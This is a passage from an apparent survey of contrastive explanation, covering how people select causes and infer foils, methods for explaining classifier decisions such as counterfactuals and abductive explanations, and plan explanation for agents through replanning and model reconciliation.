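Quillien and Lucas think people judge this way because doing so picks out causes that will matter again. Lightning is likely to start a fire in many forests, whereas oxygen is present in many places that never burn. Woodward agrees that selecting causes is useful, but considers several accounts of what it is useful for, such as finding the best point to intervene. None fits all the data, and he concludes that people sometimes select causes they should not, given their goals.

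Rules, as well as probabilities, affect which causes people pick out. In one experiment that Woodward describes, a staff member and a faculty member both take pens from a secretary's desk, although only staff are allowed to, and the secretary then cannot write down an important message. Participants say that the faculty member caused the problem more than the staff member did, even though the rule does not affect how many pens are missing.

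Quillien names another limitation of his model. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, everyone agrees that Billy's rock did not break the bottle. The model still assigns Billy's rock some credit, because it would have made the difference in some imagined cases. The later version avoids this by relying on a separate theory to exclude Billy's rock before the ranking starts.

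In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such models on a more complicated system. They taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually produced B, and either B or C usually produced D. The students then judged how likely certain hormones were to be present, how likely they would have been if another had been absent, and how responsible one hormone was for D's presence or absence. The researchers fitted the models to each student's 56 judgments.

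The best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with students' average ratings, but for individual students the correlation fell to 0.73 for judgments of responsibility and 0.64 for judgments about what would have happened. Some errors were systematic. When a mouse had all four hormones, students held A more responsible for D than the models predicted, even though A could produce D only through B. When students imagined a mouse without C, they also seemed to assume that B would stay absent if it had been absent in reality, whereas the models allowed that it might appear. Students differed in how much weight they gave to what had actually happened, and a model that ignored it was the best fit for about a fifth of them. A machine that used one of these models to select causes for the average person would therefore often choose differently from its user.

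### Correcting the recipient's mental model

The effect size model ranks causes the same way regardless of who asks. *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead treats an explanation as a way to benefit the recipient by changing their mental model. It opens with a doorman in *Alice in Wonderland*, who tells Alice there is no use knocking because he is on the same side of the door as she is. His explanation is true, but Alice can already see that.

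In their framework, somebody asks why when an event is very unlikely according to their mental model. The question is therefore evidence about what they believe, and so is their silence about earlier events. The explainer works out which mistaken beliefs would produce that pattern and considers how each possible answer would correct them. The value of an answer depends on how well the recipient would then expect the present event and later ones:

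value = p(present event) + γ × p(next event) + γ² × p(the one after that) + ...

Each p is the probability that the recipient's corrected model would assign to the event, averaged over the mental models that the recipient might have had. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the explainer cares about preventing later confusion. The explainer subtracts a penalty for the length of the answer and another, which Chandra and colleagues call a social cost, for telling people what they already know.

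An experiment with 100 online participants used a scenario in which Alice is taking her friend Bob to buy a snack in a small town with two shops, a bank and a cash machine. She may need cash, the main street may be closed for a parade, one shop may be shut, and the bank's staff may be on strike. At some point Bob asks why they are going this way. Participants chose Alice's answer by ticking any of four statements about these conditions, or none.

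The full model accounted for 88% of the variation in how often people chose each statement. Without the social cost, this fell to 51%. That version sometimes predicted that Alice would say both that she needed cash and that the main street was open. The remark about the street is true and could correct a mistaken belief, but people almost never included it. In another scenario, Alice needs cash and the bank is on strike. These facts are enough to explain the turn Bob asks about, but people also mentioned the parade because Bob would otherwise be puzzled on the way back. A version that ignored later confusion did not predict this and accounted for 81% of the variation.

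Inferring Bob's beliefs from his earlier behaviour added much less. A version that always assumed he knew of nothing unusual still accounted for 86%. This may be because there was little to infer in such a small town. The experiment also measured which statements people would choose, not whether those statements left anyone better informed. The model measures the recipient's future benefit only as reduced surprise, so a recipient who predicts every event correctly but makes bad decisions would count as well served.

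### What the recipient has to decide

Harding and colleagues instead measure an explanation by how much it improves the recipient's decisions. They reach this measure by criticising Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation, which has four conditions. The recipient must know that the fact is true. The cited event must be an actual cause of the fact in every situation the recipient considers possible in which that event occurred. The event must contain nothing superfluous, and the recipient must not already know that it occurred.

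Harding and colleagues keep the first condition and find counterexamples to the others. In one, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. For all Bob knows, it rained in Rome and she went to a tanning salon. In that case the trip did not cause the tan, so the definition rules her answer out. Halpern and Pearl would call it a partial explanation. Yet the answer is good because it lets Bob work out that Rome was sunny. One of the main things people learn from explanations is how the cited event led to the fact, and the definition leaves this out by requiring them to know it already.

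In the next example, Charlie and Dana both drank Bob's milk, and Bob knows only that at least one of them did. Either of them alone could have caused the loss, so naming both would break the rule against superfluous content. But Bob wants to speak to everyone responsible, so Alice should obviously name them both.

The thatched roof case showed that a good answer can cite an event the recipient already knows about. It can even cite one the recipient already knows was a cause, so the definition can't be repaired by requiring only that the recipient not know the event was a cause. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, and wonders if Charlie also minds that Bob forgot his birthday. Alice says, "Because you were late." Bob learns that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had.

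Harding and colleagues replace these conditions with rational speech acts, a framework from linguistics that describes a conversation in layers. The first layer is a literal listener, an imaginary recipient who takes each statement at face value. When told that the fact happened because of some event, the literal listener discards every possibility in which that event was not an actual cause and keeps the others in their original proportions. The second layer is a pragmatic speaker, who predicts what the literal listener would do after each possible statement and chooses the statement with the best result, after subtracting the effort of saying and understanding it. The third layer is a pragmatic listener, who asks why the speaker chose this statement and not another, which is how Bob learns from Alice's silence about the birthday.

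The best result depends on the listener's decision problem, which consists of the available actions and the payoff of each in every possible situation. In one version of the thatched-roof case, fires need both thatch and drought, but Bob doesn't know this. He gives equal probability to four possibilities: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. His own roof is thatched too. Replacing it has a payoff of 0, while keeping it has a payoff of 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise.

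Alice can truthfully cite the thatch or the drought. Each answer rules out just one of the four ideas, so the two are equally informative but not equally useful. In the framework, a listener is more likely to choose an action with a higher expected payoff, and a parameter controls the strength of this tendency. The results below are for the literal listener with the parameter set to 1.

| Alice's answer | Idea ruled out | Expected payoff of keeping the roof | Chance that Bob replaces it |
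|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | −0.50 | 62% |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | only drought matters | −1.00 | 73% |
| "Because there was a drought" | only thatch matters | −0.33 | 58% |

Alice's true statement about the drought makes Bob slightly more likely to choose wrongly than if she had said nothing. The example depends on Bob sometimes taking the action with the worse expected payoff. If he always took the better one, he would replace the roof whatever she said.

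Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's expected payoff after hearing it minus the expected payoff without it. They apply this definition to an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a doctor cites bleeding, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen took this to show that different contexts call for different kinds of explanatory relation. Harding and colleagues argue instead that all four speakers cite parts of the same causal model, but are helping different listeners make different decisions.

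Often the speaker does not know what the listener has to decide. The framework then assumes the listener is playing a "manipulation game". The listener picks one variable to change, the background conditions vary according to their probabilities, and the listener scores whenever the change would alter whether the fact occurs. In the forest, changing the spark alters the outcome whenever oxygen is present, which is 99% of the time. Changing the oxygen works only when there is a spark, which is 5% of the time. A helpful speaker will therefore mention the spark. When either of two causes is enough, changing one works only if the other is absent. The common cause is then more useful to hear about, because the rarer one is more often absent. This is the same reversal that the effect size model produces. Harding and colleagues point out that sampling cases close to what happened turns the game's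 score into a version of that model.

Since speakers choose in this way, listeners can draw inferences from the choice. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2020), in *Learning from explanations*, show that someone told that a lit match caused a fire also learns something about how normal the match was. An unusual cause suggests that the fire needed more than one cause. A machine that picked causes by some other rule, such as listing the largest numbers first, could therefore mislead people even if everything it listed were true.

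People also explain things to recipients who have nothing left to decide, so usefulness for decisions cannot be all that guides selection. *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) asked participants to play a doctor whose patient is dying of a disease that a virus, heavy drinking in youth or both may have caused. The patient has only days to live and gave up alcohol long ago, so no answer can affect what they do. About half of the participants said they considered the patient's temperament. When an insecure patient had both the virus and a history of heavy drinking, these participants tended to mention only the virus, while the other half usually mentioned both.

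For the tactful half, a model that counted the patient's likely regret against an explanation accounted for 84% of the variation in their answers, compared with 58% for a model that did not. In the fitted model, they also gave less weight to whether the patient drew a false conclusion about what had caused the disease. Each statement they made was true, but a patient who heard only about the virus might conclude that drinking had played no part. People therefore disagree about whether an explainer should leave out a cause to be kind, and a machine that imitated human selection would have to follow one view or the other.

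### Guessing the foil

Before choosing a cause, an explainer has to know which foil the recipient has in mind. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people infer the foil when the question doesn't state it. They wrote 15 vignettes, three variations on each of five short scenarios. In one vignette, a room is hot, Frank would like it cooler, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The asker might be wondering why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, or why Sally acted and not Frank.

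All 200 participants read the 15 vignettes, but each answered only one type of question about them. One group chose what the questioner had meant from three options. The other three groups chose from three events that matched those options. One of these groups did not know what had happened and chose what could happen next, which Besch and Gerstenberg call prior expectation. Another knew what had happened and chose the event closest to it (closeness). The last group also knew what had happened and chose what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

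They then compared how often people chose each of the 45 options. The choice of foil had a correlation of 0.58 with prior expectation, 0.62 with closeness and 0.82 with hindsight expectation. Hindsight expectation was also the best predictor in a model that combined all three measures, and in a separate analysis of individual choices. In that analysis, closeness predicted foils moderately well, while prior expectation did worse than assuming that all three options were equally likely. The researchers explain this by suggesting that the event itself changes what seems possible. Before anyone moves, Frank is an obvious person to act. Once Sally has opened the window, it is clear that she wanted to cool the room, so the natural alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

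This fits the idea that people ask why when something surprises them, but the test is not very demanding. "What do you think could have happened instead?" is almost a request for a foil, so its answers should match the foils people chose. Prior and hindsight expectation were also closely correlated (0.86). Participants chose from ready-made options, and because they read the questions, they could not hear which word a speaker stressed.

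Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models released between 2023 and 2025, sampling 50 answers to each question. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent foil matched the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in six and Qwen2.5-7B's in five. Guessing among three options would produce five matches on average.

The link between foils and expectations was weaker in the models than in people. Hindsight expectation accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choice of foil, but for 37% in GPT-5.2, 31% in Llama, 16% in Mistral and 3% in Qwen. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three measures predicted any model's foils better than chance. A model could still be useful if it chose the right foil for reasons unlike a person's, and Llama often chose the right one. But people couldn't use a model's stated expectations to predict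 when it would choose the wrong foil.

Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil themselves. A machine could also predict the answer the user would have given and use that as the foil, or ask which alternative they had in mind.

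## How is a contrastive explanation of a classification computed?

A system that knows the foil still has to work out what made the difference between it and the fact. Much of the research on this concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several classes. Miller imagines one that labels a picture as a crow. If somebody asks why, the program could reasonably list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But somebody who asks why it chose crow instead of magpie already knows that the picture shows a bird, and magpies have beaks and feathers too. A good answer would mention only what differs, such as the magpie's white markings.

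### A definition from causal models

Miller formally defines this idea using structural causal models. His worked example is a program that identifies small creatures from a few features, some of which are shown here.

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | 2 |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | 0 |

An explanation of the program has to describe how an animal's features cause the label the program gives it, even though in nature the animal's genes cause both its features and its species.

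Suppose the program labels a picture as a bee, and somebody asks why it chose bee rather than fly. Miller defines the answer as a pair. The first half, "a stinger and four wings", must be part of a cause of the fact (bee). The second half, "no stinger and two wings", must be part of what would cause the foil (fly) under some other setting of the model's variables. The two halves must have no values in common, which is how Miller expresses Lipton's Difference Condition, and the pair must include every difference that qualifies. The answer leaves out six legs and five eyes because bees and flies share them.

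The explainer can answer without knowing every cause of the fact, as in Lipton's example of choosing a play. Knowing that the creature has four wings is enough to explain why the program did not classify it as a fly.

Miller defines a separate answer for the question "Why P this time but Q last time?", which compares two actual cases. The answer pairs a cause of P with a cause of Q. If the bank has replaced its loan program since last year, an applicant whose circumstances haven't changed may get a different result, and Miller's general definition allows the answer to cite the changed equation. He knew of no earlier work in explainable AI on this question.

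The definition specifies which answers count as contrastive explanations, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find them. Finding one for an imagined foil requires searching through other settings of the variables, and the number of settings doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature. The definition also assumes that the variables have names like "stinger", but a neural network that classifies photographs receives only pixels.

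### Searching for the nearest different input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to produce counterfactual explanations without a causal model. These explanations describe how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to somebody who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without requiring the bank to reveal how its program works.

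The method looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f(x′) is the program's output for the altered input, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term grows as the output gets further from y′, and the second grows as the input changes more. λ sets how much the first term counts, and the method raises it until the output is close enough to y′. The search adjusts the input and keeps the neural network's weights fixed, while training adjusts the weights and keeps the examples fixed, so the same optimisation software can do both. The search may stop at a solution that is only better than those near it, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. Each explanation takes a few short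 optimisations, which is little computation compared with training the network.

The choice of distance affects the explanation more than the choice of software does. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. Suppose a bank approves a loan if income minus three times debts is at least £15,000, and an applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. The applicant would qualify with £15,000 more income or £5,000 less debt. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000, these changes have distances of 1.5 and 2.5, so the explanation will mention income, which has the smaller distance. If other people's debts varied more, typically by £5,000, the distance for debt would fall to 1 and the explanation would mention debt instead, even though the bank's rule was the same.

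Adding up the changes in this way also favours explanations that alter few features. If the bank squared each scaled change before adding them, the nearest solution in the first case would be to earn about £11,000 more and owe about £1,300 less, which is harder to understand.

Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but with plain squared distances the search returned absurd values such as 0.3 and −1. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the search returned equally absurd grade averages, such as 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another.

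The scaled, unsquared distance gave sensible counterfactuals, which showed that the network was biased. One black student would have needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, and would also have had to be white. None of the counterfactuals for white students changed race, although the same network made their predictions. A counterfactual that changes somebody's race therefore shows that the decision depended on race, but the decision may still have depended on it when the counterfactual leaves race unchanged.

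The method treats features as independent, so it may change one and leave another that would normally change with it. Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people checking their records for errors do not need one. People who want to act on the explanation might need one, because an applicant who gets the extra income by changing jobs could then get a lower score for having a short job history.

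Some counterfactuals concern what is missing from the input. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) borrow the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a feature whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, while a pertinent negative is one that must be absent. For example, a diagnosis may depend on the patient having no chills and not coughing up sputum. For an image classifier, a pertinent negative could be a stroke that would turn one handwritten digit into another. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, so methods for one work for the other.

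### Sets of features that guarantee or change the output

A search of this kind finds an altered input that changes the output, but it does not prove which features the decision depends on. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) obtain proofs by translating the classifier into logical formulas. They define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output while the others keep their actual values. A set is minimal if removing any one feature would make it fail the definition.

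Suppose a program approves a loan if the applicant has enough income and either collateral or a guarantor. An applicant with all three gets the loan.

| Kind of explanation | Sets of features |
|---|---|
| Abductive | {income, collateral} and {income, guarantor} |
| Contrastive | {income} and {collateral, guarantor} |

Income and collateral are enough for approval, with or without a guarantor. Losing the income would change the decision, but losing the collateral would not, because the applicant would still have a guarantor.

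Either row of the table can be worked out from the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the example, a set that hits both contrastive explanations must contain income and either collateral or guarantor, which gives the two abductive explanations. In the other direction, income alone hits both abductive explanations, and a set without income must contain both collateral and guarantor, which gives the two contrastive explanations.

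Every abductive explanation hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that the two share at least one feature. If they shared none, one could hold every feature in the abductive explanation fixed and still change the output by changing the features in the contrastive one. This is impossible, because fixing the features in an abductive explanation guarantees the output.

Suppose we fix the features in a set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The output could change only if all the features in some contrastive explanation were free to change, but each contrastive explanation now has at least one fixed feature. The fixed features therefore guarantee the output, and if the set is minimal, it is an abductive explanation. The same reasoning with the two kinds of explanation swapped proves the other half. Ignatiev and colleagues take the underlying result from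 Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

This relationship can reveal explanations that people overlook, including one missing from the paper. Its running example is a program that predicts that somebody will read an item if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For an item with all three properties, Ignatiev and colleagues inspect the program and conclude that {short, new thread} is the only abductive explanation. But {short, known author} also guarantees the prediction. The rule has the same form as the loan rule, and deriving the abductive explanations from the contrastive ones gives both.

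Contrastive explanations are the useful ones for a refused applicant. Somebody with enough income but no collateral or guarantor has one abductive explanation, {collateral, guarantor}, because lacking both guarantees refusal. They also have two contrastive explanations, {collateral} and {guarantor}, from which they can learn that getting either would be enough for approval.

Listing every explanation can be impractical. If a loan had ten requirements, each with its own two options (such as collateral or a guarantor), an applicant who satisfied both options for every requirement would have ten contrastive explanations and 1,024 abductive ones.

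Finding a single abductive explanation takes fewer steps. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a procedure that starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a separate tool checks whether any change to the released features could alter the output. If so, the procedure fixes the latest feature again. For the approved loan, releasing income could lead to refusal, so income stays fixed. Collateral can be released because the guarantor is still fixed. Releasing the guarantor as well could lead to refusal, so the result is {income, guarantor}. Trying the guarantor before the collateral would have given {income, collateral}.

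The procedure needs only one check per feature, but for a neural network each check can be very slow. Huang and Marques-Silva made the checks easier by considering only inputs within a chosen distance of the original, so the guarantee holds only within that distance. They tested the procedure on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five input features and 300 units. Earlier exact methods had handled networks with a few tens of units. They allowed up to 80 minutes per check. If a check runs out of time, the procedure keeps the feature fixed, so the resulting set still guarantees the output but may contain unnecessary features.

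### Is a counterfactual enough?

*Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) distinguishes between explaining why the fact occurred instead of the foil and explaining what would have brought the foil about. Miller complains that most tools for answering "why not?" questions do only the second, returning a counterfactual without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil. He concedes that the distinction may be trivial for an algorithm, but considers it crucial to helping people understand a decision.

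In simple cases the gap is trivial. The statement about the £30,000 and £45,000 incomes already contains both halves of Miller's pair, and a program can always list the features that differ between the original and altered inputs. But the changes needed to reach the foil are not always reasons for the fact.

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, give an example with two rules for classifying seabirds. A bird is a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It is a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The program is given a large white bird with a pouch and webbed feet, and classifies it as a pelican. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird. The rule for pelicans doesn't include size, so listing both differences wrongly suggests that the bird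 is a pelican partly because it is large.

Their framework addresses this by computing a reason for the fact, a reason for the foil and any context that the two share, while keeping the total as short as possible. For the seabird, the resulting explanation is that the bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and that it would be a seagull if it had no pouch, was small and had a grey wing. The bird's size is no longer given as a reason for its being a pelican. However, the bird does not need a grey wing to be a seagull, since its white body and webbed feet already satisfy that part of the rule. The grey wing is included because it makes the reason shorter. Geibinger and colleagues therefore define a separate problem for finding the smallest change. An applicant refused by a bank needs the smallest change to know what to do next, and the reasons to understand why the bank refused them.

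The framework can also compare two actual cases. Suppose that, under the loan rule above, the applicant and the neighbour both have enough income and no collateral, but only the neighbour has a guarantor. In the shortest answer, the shared context is "enough income and no collateral", the reason for the neighbour's approval is "a guarantor", and the reason for the applicant's refusal is "no guarantor". A helpful bank clerk would say something similar, and the shared facts remain available if the applicant asks about them.

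Computing both reasons is hard. Geibinger and colleagues prove that most of their problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems. Roughly, a program has to guess a short explanation and then check that it holds in every possible case, and even the checking may take exponential time. They tried their software on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, and these trees were only three or four tests deep.

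Even a correct formal explanation can be misstated in words. In one example, a decision tree classified irises by their petals. The software found that a flower was a versicolor rather than a virginica because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide. The shared context was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm. The paper instead states that a petal longer than 4.75 cm would have made the flower a virginica, but according to the software's formulas, that flower would still have been a versicolor.

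### Contrast inside a language classifier

Logical methods need features that a person could list, such as income or petal width, but a neural network that classifies text has only unlabelled activations. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) work directly with these activations.

The last layer of such a classifier usually has a list of weights for each class. It scores each class by multiplying each activation by the corresponding weight and adding up the results, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a network predicts a person's profession from a short biography, and its last layer receives two activations, 2 and 3.

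| Class | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 3, 2 | 12 |
| Surgeon | 1, 2 | 8 |
| Accountant | 3, 0 | 6 |

The network chooses dentist, and which activation explains that choice depends on the foil. Subtracting the surgeon's weights from the dentist's leaves (2, 0), so only the first activation favours dentist over surgeon. The second adds 6 to both scores. Subtracting the accountant's weights from the dentist's leaves (0, 2), so only the second activation favours dentist over accountant.

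In a real network, with many activations, the difference between the two lists of weights defines a direction, which Jacovi and colleagues call u. They keep only the part of the activations h that lies along it:

contrastive part of h = [(u · h) ÷ (u · u)] × u

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. This operation, called a projection, discards everything that supports the fact and the foil equally, and it takes very little computation.

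The projection is a list of numbers, so to find out which parts of the text it depends on, the researchers hide a word, or remove a concept such as gender from the activations. They then measure how much this changes the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. Suppose the network gives dentist a probability of 60% and surgeon 20%, so dentist's share is 0.75. If hiding a word makes both 30%, the share falls to 0.5 and the word scores 0.25. Words that favour the foil get negative scores. Scoring every word requires running the network again for each one.

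Jacovi and colleagues applied this to a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such networks tend to conclude that a sentence follows when it repeats words from the other. Removing information about repeated words had an effect of 0.433 when the foil was "neither", but only 0.006 when the foil was "contradicts". The network relied on repetition to rule out "neither" but hardly at all to rule out "contradicts", which an explanation without a foil would not have shown.

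A second test in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* used biographies from 27 professions. The network relied on gender most heavily when choosing paralegal over attorney, with an effect of 0.804. The next highest effect was 0.225, for professor and teacher. Only 9% of the paralegals in the data were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. Hiding names and pronouns reduced paralegal's share by about 10.5 percentage points when the foil was attorney, and by 0.02 points when it was composer.

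With 27 professions, every prediction has 26 possible foils. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that choosing one is not trivial. When the network makes a mistake, the right answer is a natural foil, since a developer will want to know why the network gave the wrong answer instead. Jacovi and colleagues found that for such mistakes, the word that mattered most without a stated foil was usually also the word that mattered most for one of the foils, most often the right answer. They suggest that an explanation without a stated foil may have an implicit one.

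The method's main weakness is that it examines only the last layer. Its technique for removing a concept also removes only the information that a linear classifier, one that adds up weighted activations, could detect. If removing the concept has no effect, the network may still have used it in an earlier layer. This may have happened when the researchers tried to remove information about negation. The attempt was inconclusive, so they added negations to sentences by hand instead.

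Contrastive explanations are harder to compute for a large language model that generates text, because each word it produces is a choice among tens of thousands of alternatives and the input may be very long. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) warns that hiding parts of the input one at a time may then be intractable. It proposes using gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would alter the likelihood of one word relative to another. A single calculation covers the whole input for a given pair of words, but it describes only the effect of small changes, not of a large change such as removing a word.

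Guarantees are even further off for large language models, which have billions of weights. The networks that Huang and Marques-Silva could explain had 300 units, and the software that Geibinger and colleagues built in 2025 to compute both reasons worked on trees that a person could draw by hand. For a large model, the practical choice is between a counterfactual, which anyone can verify by running the model on the altered input, and an estimate of what separated the fact from the foil, which is harder to check.

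## How is a contrastive explanation of an agent's actions computed?

An agent chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, so the foil may be another action, a whole plan or a goal. A classifier gives only one answer to each input, and its foil is another label from a fixed list. Someone who sees a delivery robot turn left may wonder why it didn't turn right, why it isn't taking a shorter route, or why it is fetching this parcel first. An agent's actions also depend on each other. The robot may turn left because of a parcel it has to collect ten minutes from now, and an explanation that compared only the two turns would miss this.

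Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 participants videos of plans in three settings and collected their questions. Of the 168 questions, 157 were why-questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive patterns. In the most common pattern, participants asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out (75 questions). They also asked why it used one action and not another at a certain point (35), why it left an action out (17), and about order or timing (24).

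The most common pattern uses "not-P" as its foil. This foil has a definite meaning for a plan, because a program can look for another plan that doesn't include the action, though some philosophers consider "not-P" an empty foil.

### Planning again with the foil

A planner is a program that takes a description of a task and finds a sequence of actions that completes it. The description lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Krarup and colleagues turn the user's foil into an extra constraint on the task, run the same planner again, and show the user the old and new plans side by side with the differences highlighted.

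In one example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets in a warehouse. Only one robot fits at a shelf at a time, and a robot must prepare a shelf before a pallet can go on it. In the original plan, Tom prepares both shelves and Jerry moves both pallets, which takes 20 minutes. The user notices that Tom visits the shelf with the second pallet early on, and asks why Tom doesn't load it. The program adds a new fact to the task description, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", and makes it part of the goal. Only the loading action can make this fact true, so any plan that reaches the new goal must include that action. The planner's new plan takes 23.5 minutes.

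The user learns from the comparison that the suggestion would add 3.5 minutes, but has to study the timetable to find out why. There, Jerry waits 11 minutes with the first pallet until Tom is out of the way. Miller's complaint about counterfactuals applies here too.

A foil usually specifies only part of a plan, and the planner may fill in the rest in a way that doesn't address the user's question. When the question was why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan had Tom prepare it, but neither robot then put anything there. Krarup and colleagues also wrote a stricter constraint requiring the action to contribute to a goal. The planner satisfied it with a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again.

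Sometimes the new plan is better than the original. The best plan is so hard to find that planners often return a reasonable one instead, and adding a constraint can steer the search away from a bad region. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions on 12 standard problems. In one problem, replacing a single action shortened the plan from 256 units of time to about 171. In such a case, the correct answer to "Why not B?" is that the planner missed a better option.

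The extra constraint typically added less than four seconds to the time needed to find a first plan. But for 86 of the 840 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit. Thirty of these asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out, which was also the type of question the human participants asked most often. If no plan works without the action, that is a good explanation for including it. But the planner may have just needed more time, and the software could not distinguish these two cases.

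### Model reconciliation

Replanning relies on the planner's own description of the task, so it doesn't show users where their mental model is wrong. For example, a robot called Fetch may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so to take a block somewhere, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger would expect it to skip the tucking. If they asked why it didn't, a planner would find no plan without that step, so they would learn that tucking was necessary but not that it prevents a fall.

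Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose that the robot should explain its plan by correcting the human's model of the task. (It could instead do what the human expects, but Fetch would then risk falling over.) A correction adds or removes one item, such as a precondition or an effect, and must agree with the robot's own model. A set of corrections is a complete explanation if, in the corrected model,

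cost of the robot's plan = lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal

The best explanation is the smallest complete one. The next table applies the definition to Fetch, assuming every action costs the same.

| Corrections | Cheapest plan in the corrected model | Is Fetch's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | pick up, move, put down | no, tucking looks unnecessary |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | pick up, tuck, move, put down | yes |
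| Moving requires a lowered torso | pick up, lower torso, move, put down | no, it doesn't seem to lower the torso |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | pick up, tuck, lower torso, move, put down | no, a step seems to be missing |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | pick up, tuck or lower torso, move, put down | yes |

The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. This satisfies the human for now, but the plan will look wrong again if they later learn that the torso must also be lowered. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. The explanation in the last row is monotonic, but it takes two corrections instead of one.

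To find the smallest complete explanation, the program starts from the human's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each attempt, it checks whether the robot's plan is optimal. It prioritizes corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or the plan the human would expect. The search can still be slow, because ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

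How much the program can leave out depends on the task. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough. In delivery problems with five differences, the program needed four or five, so it explained almost everything.

The human does not have to name a foil, because the corrections make the robot's plan at least as good as every alternative the human could think of. The human may get more information than they wanted. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a variant in which the human names one or more foils and the robot's plan only has to match or beat those. If the human isn't satisfied, they can name another foil.

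The method selects corrections by counting them, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. The method also assumes that the robot knows the human's model, which in practice it would have to learn, and that the human can work out the best plan in that model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people are not perfectly rational planners, but they report encouraging user studies. In one, most participants correctly judged a simulated robot's routes through a building after the robot told them what was missing from their map. In another, participants explained routes themselves, and most gave the smallest complete explanation when asked to reveal as little as possible.

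The explanation stays true because corrections must agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, the same search could find false corrections that make a plan look optimal.

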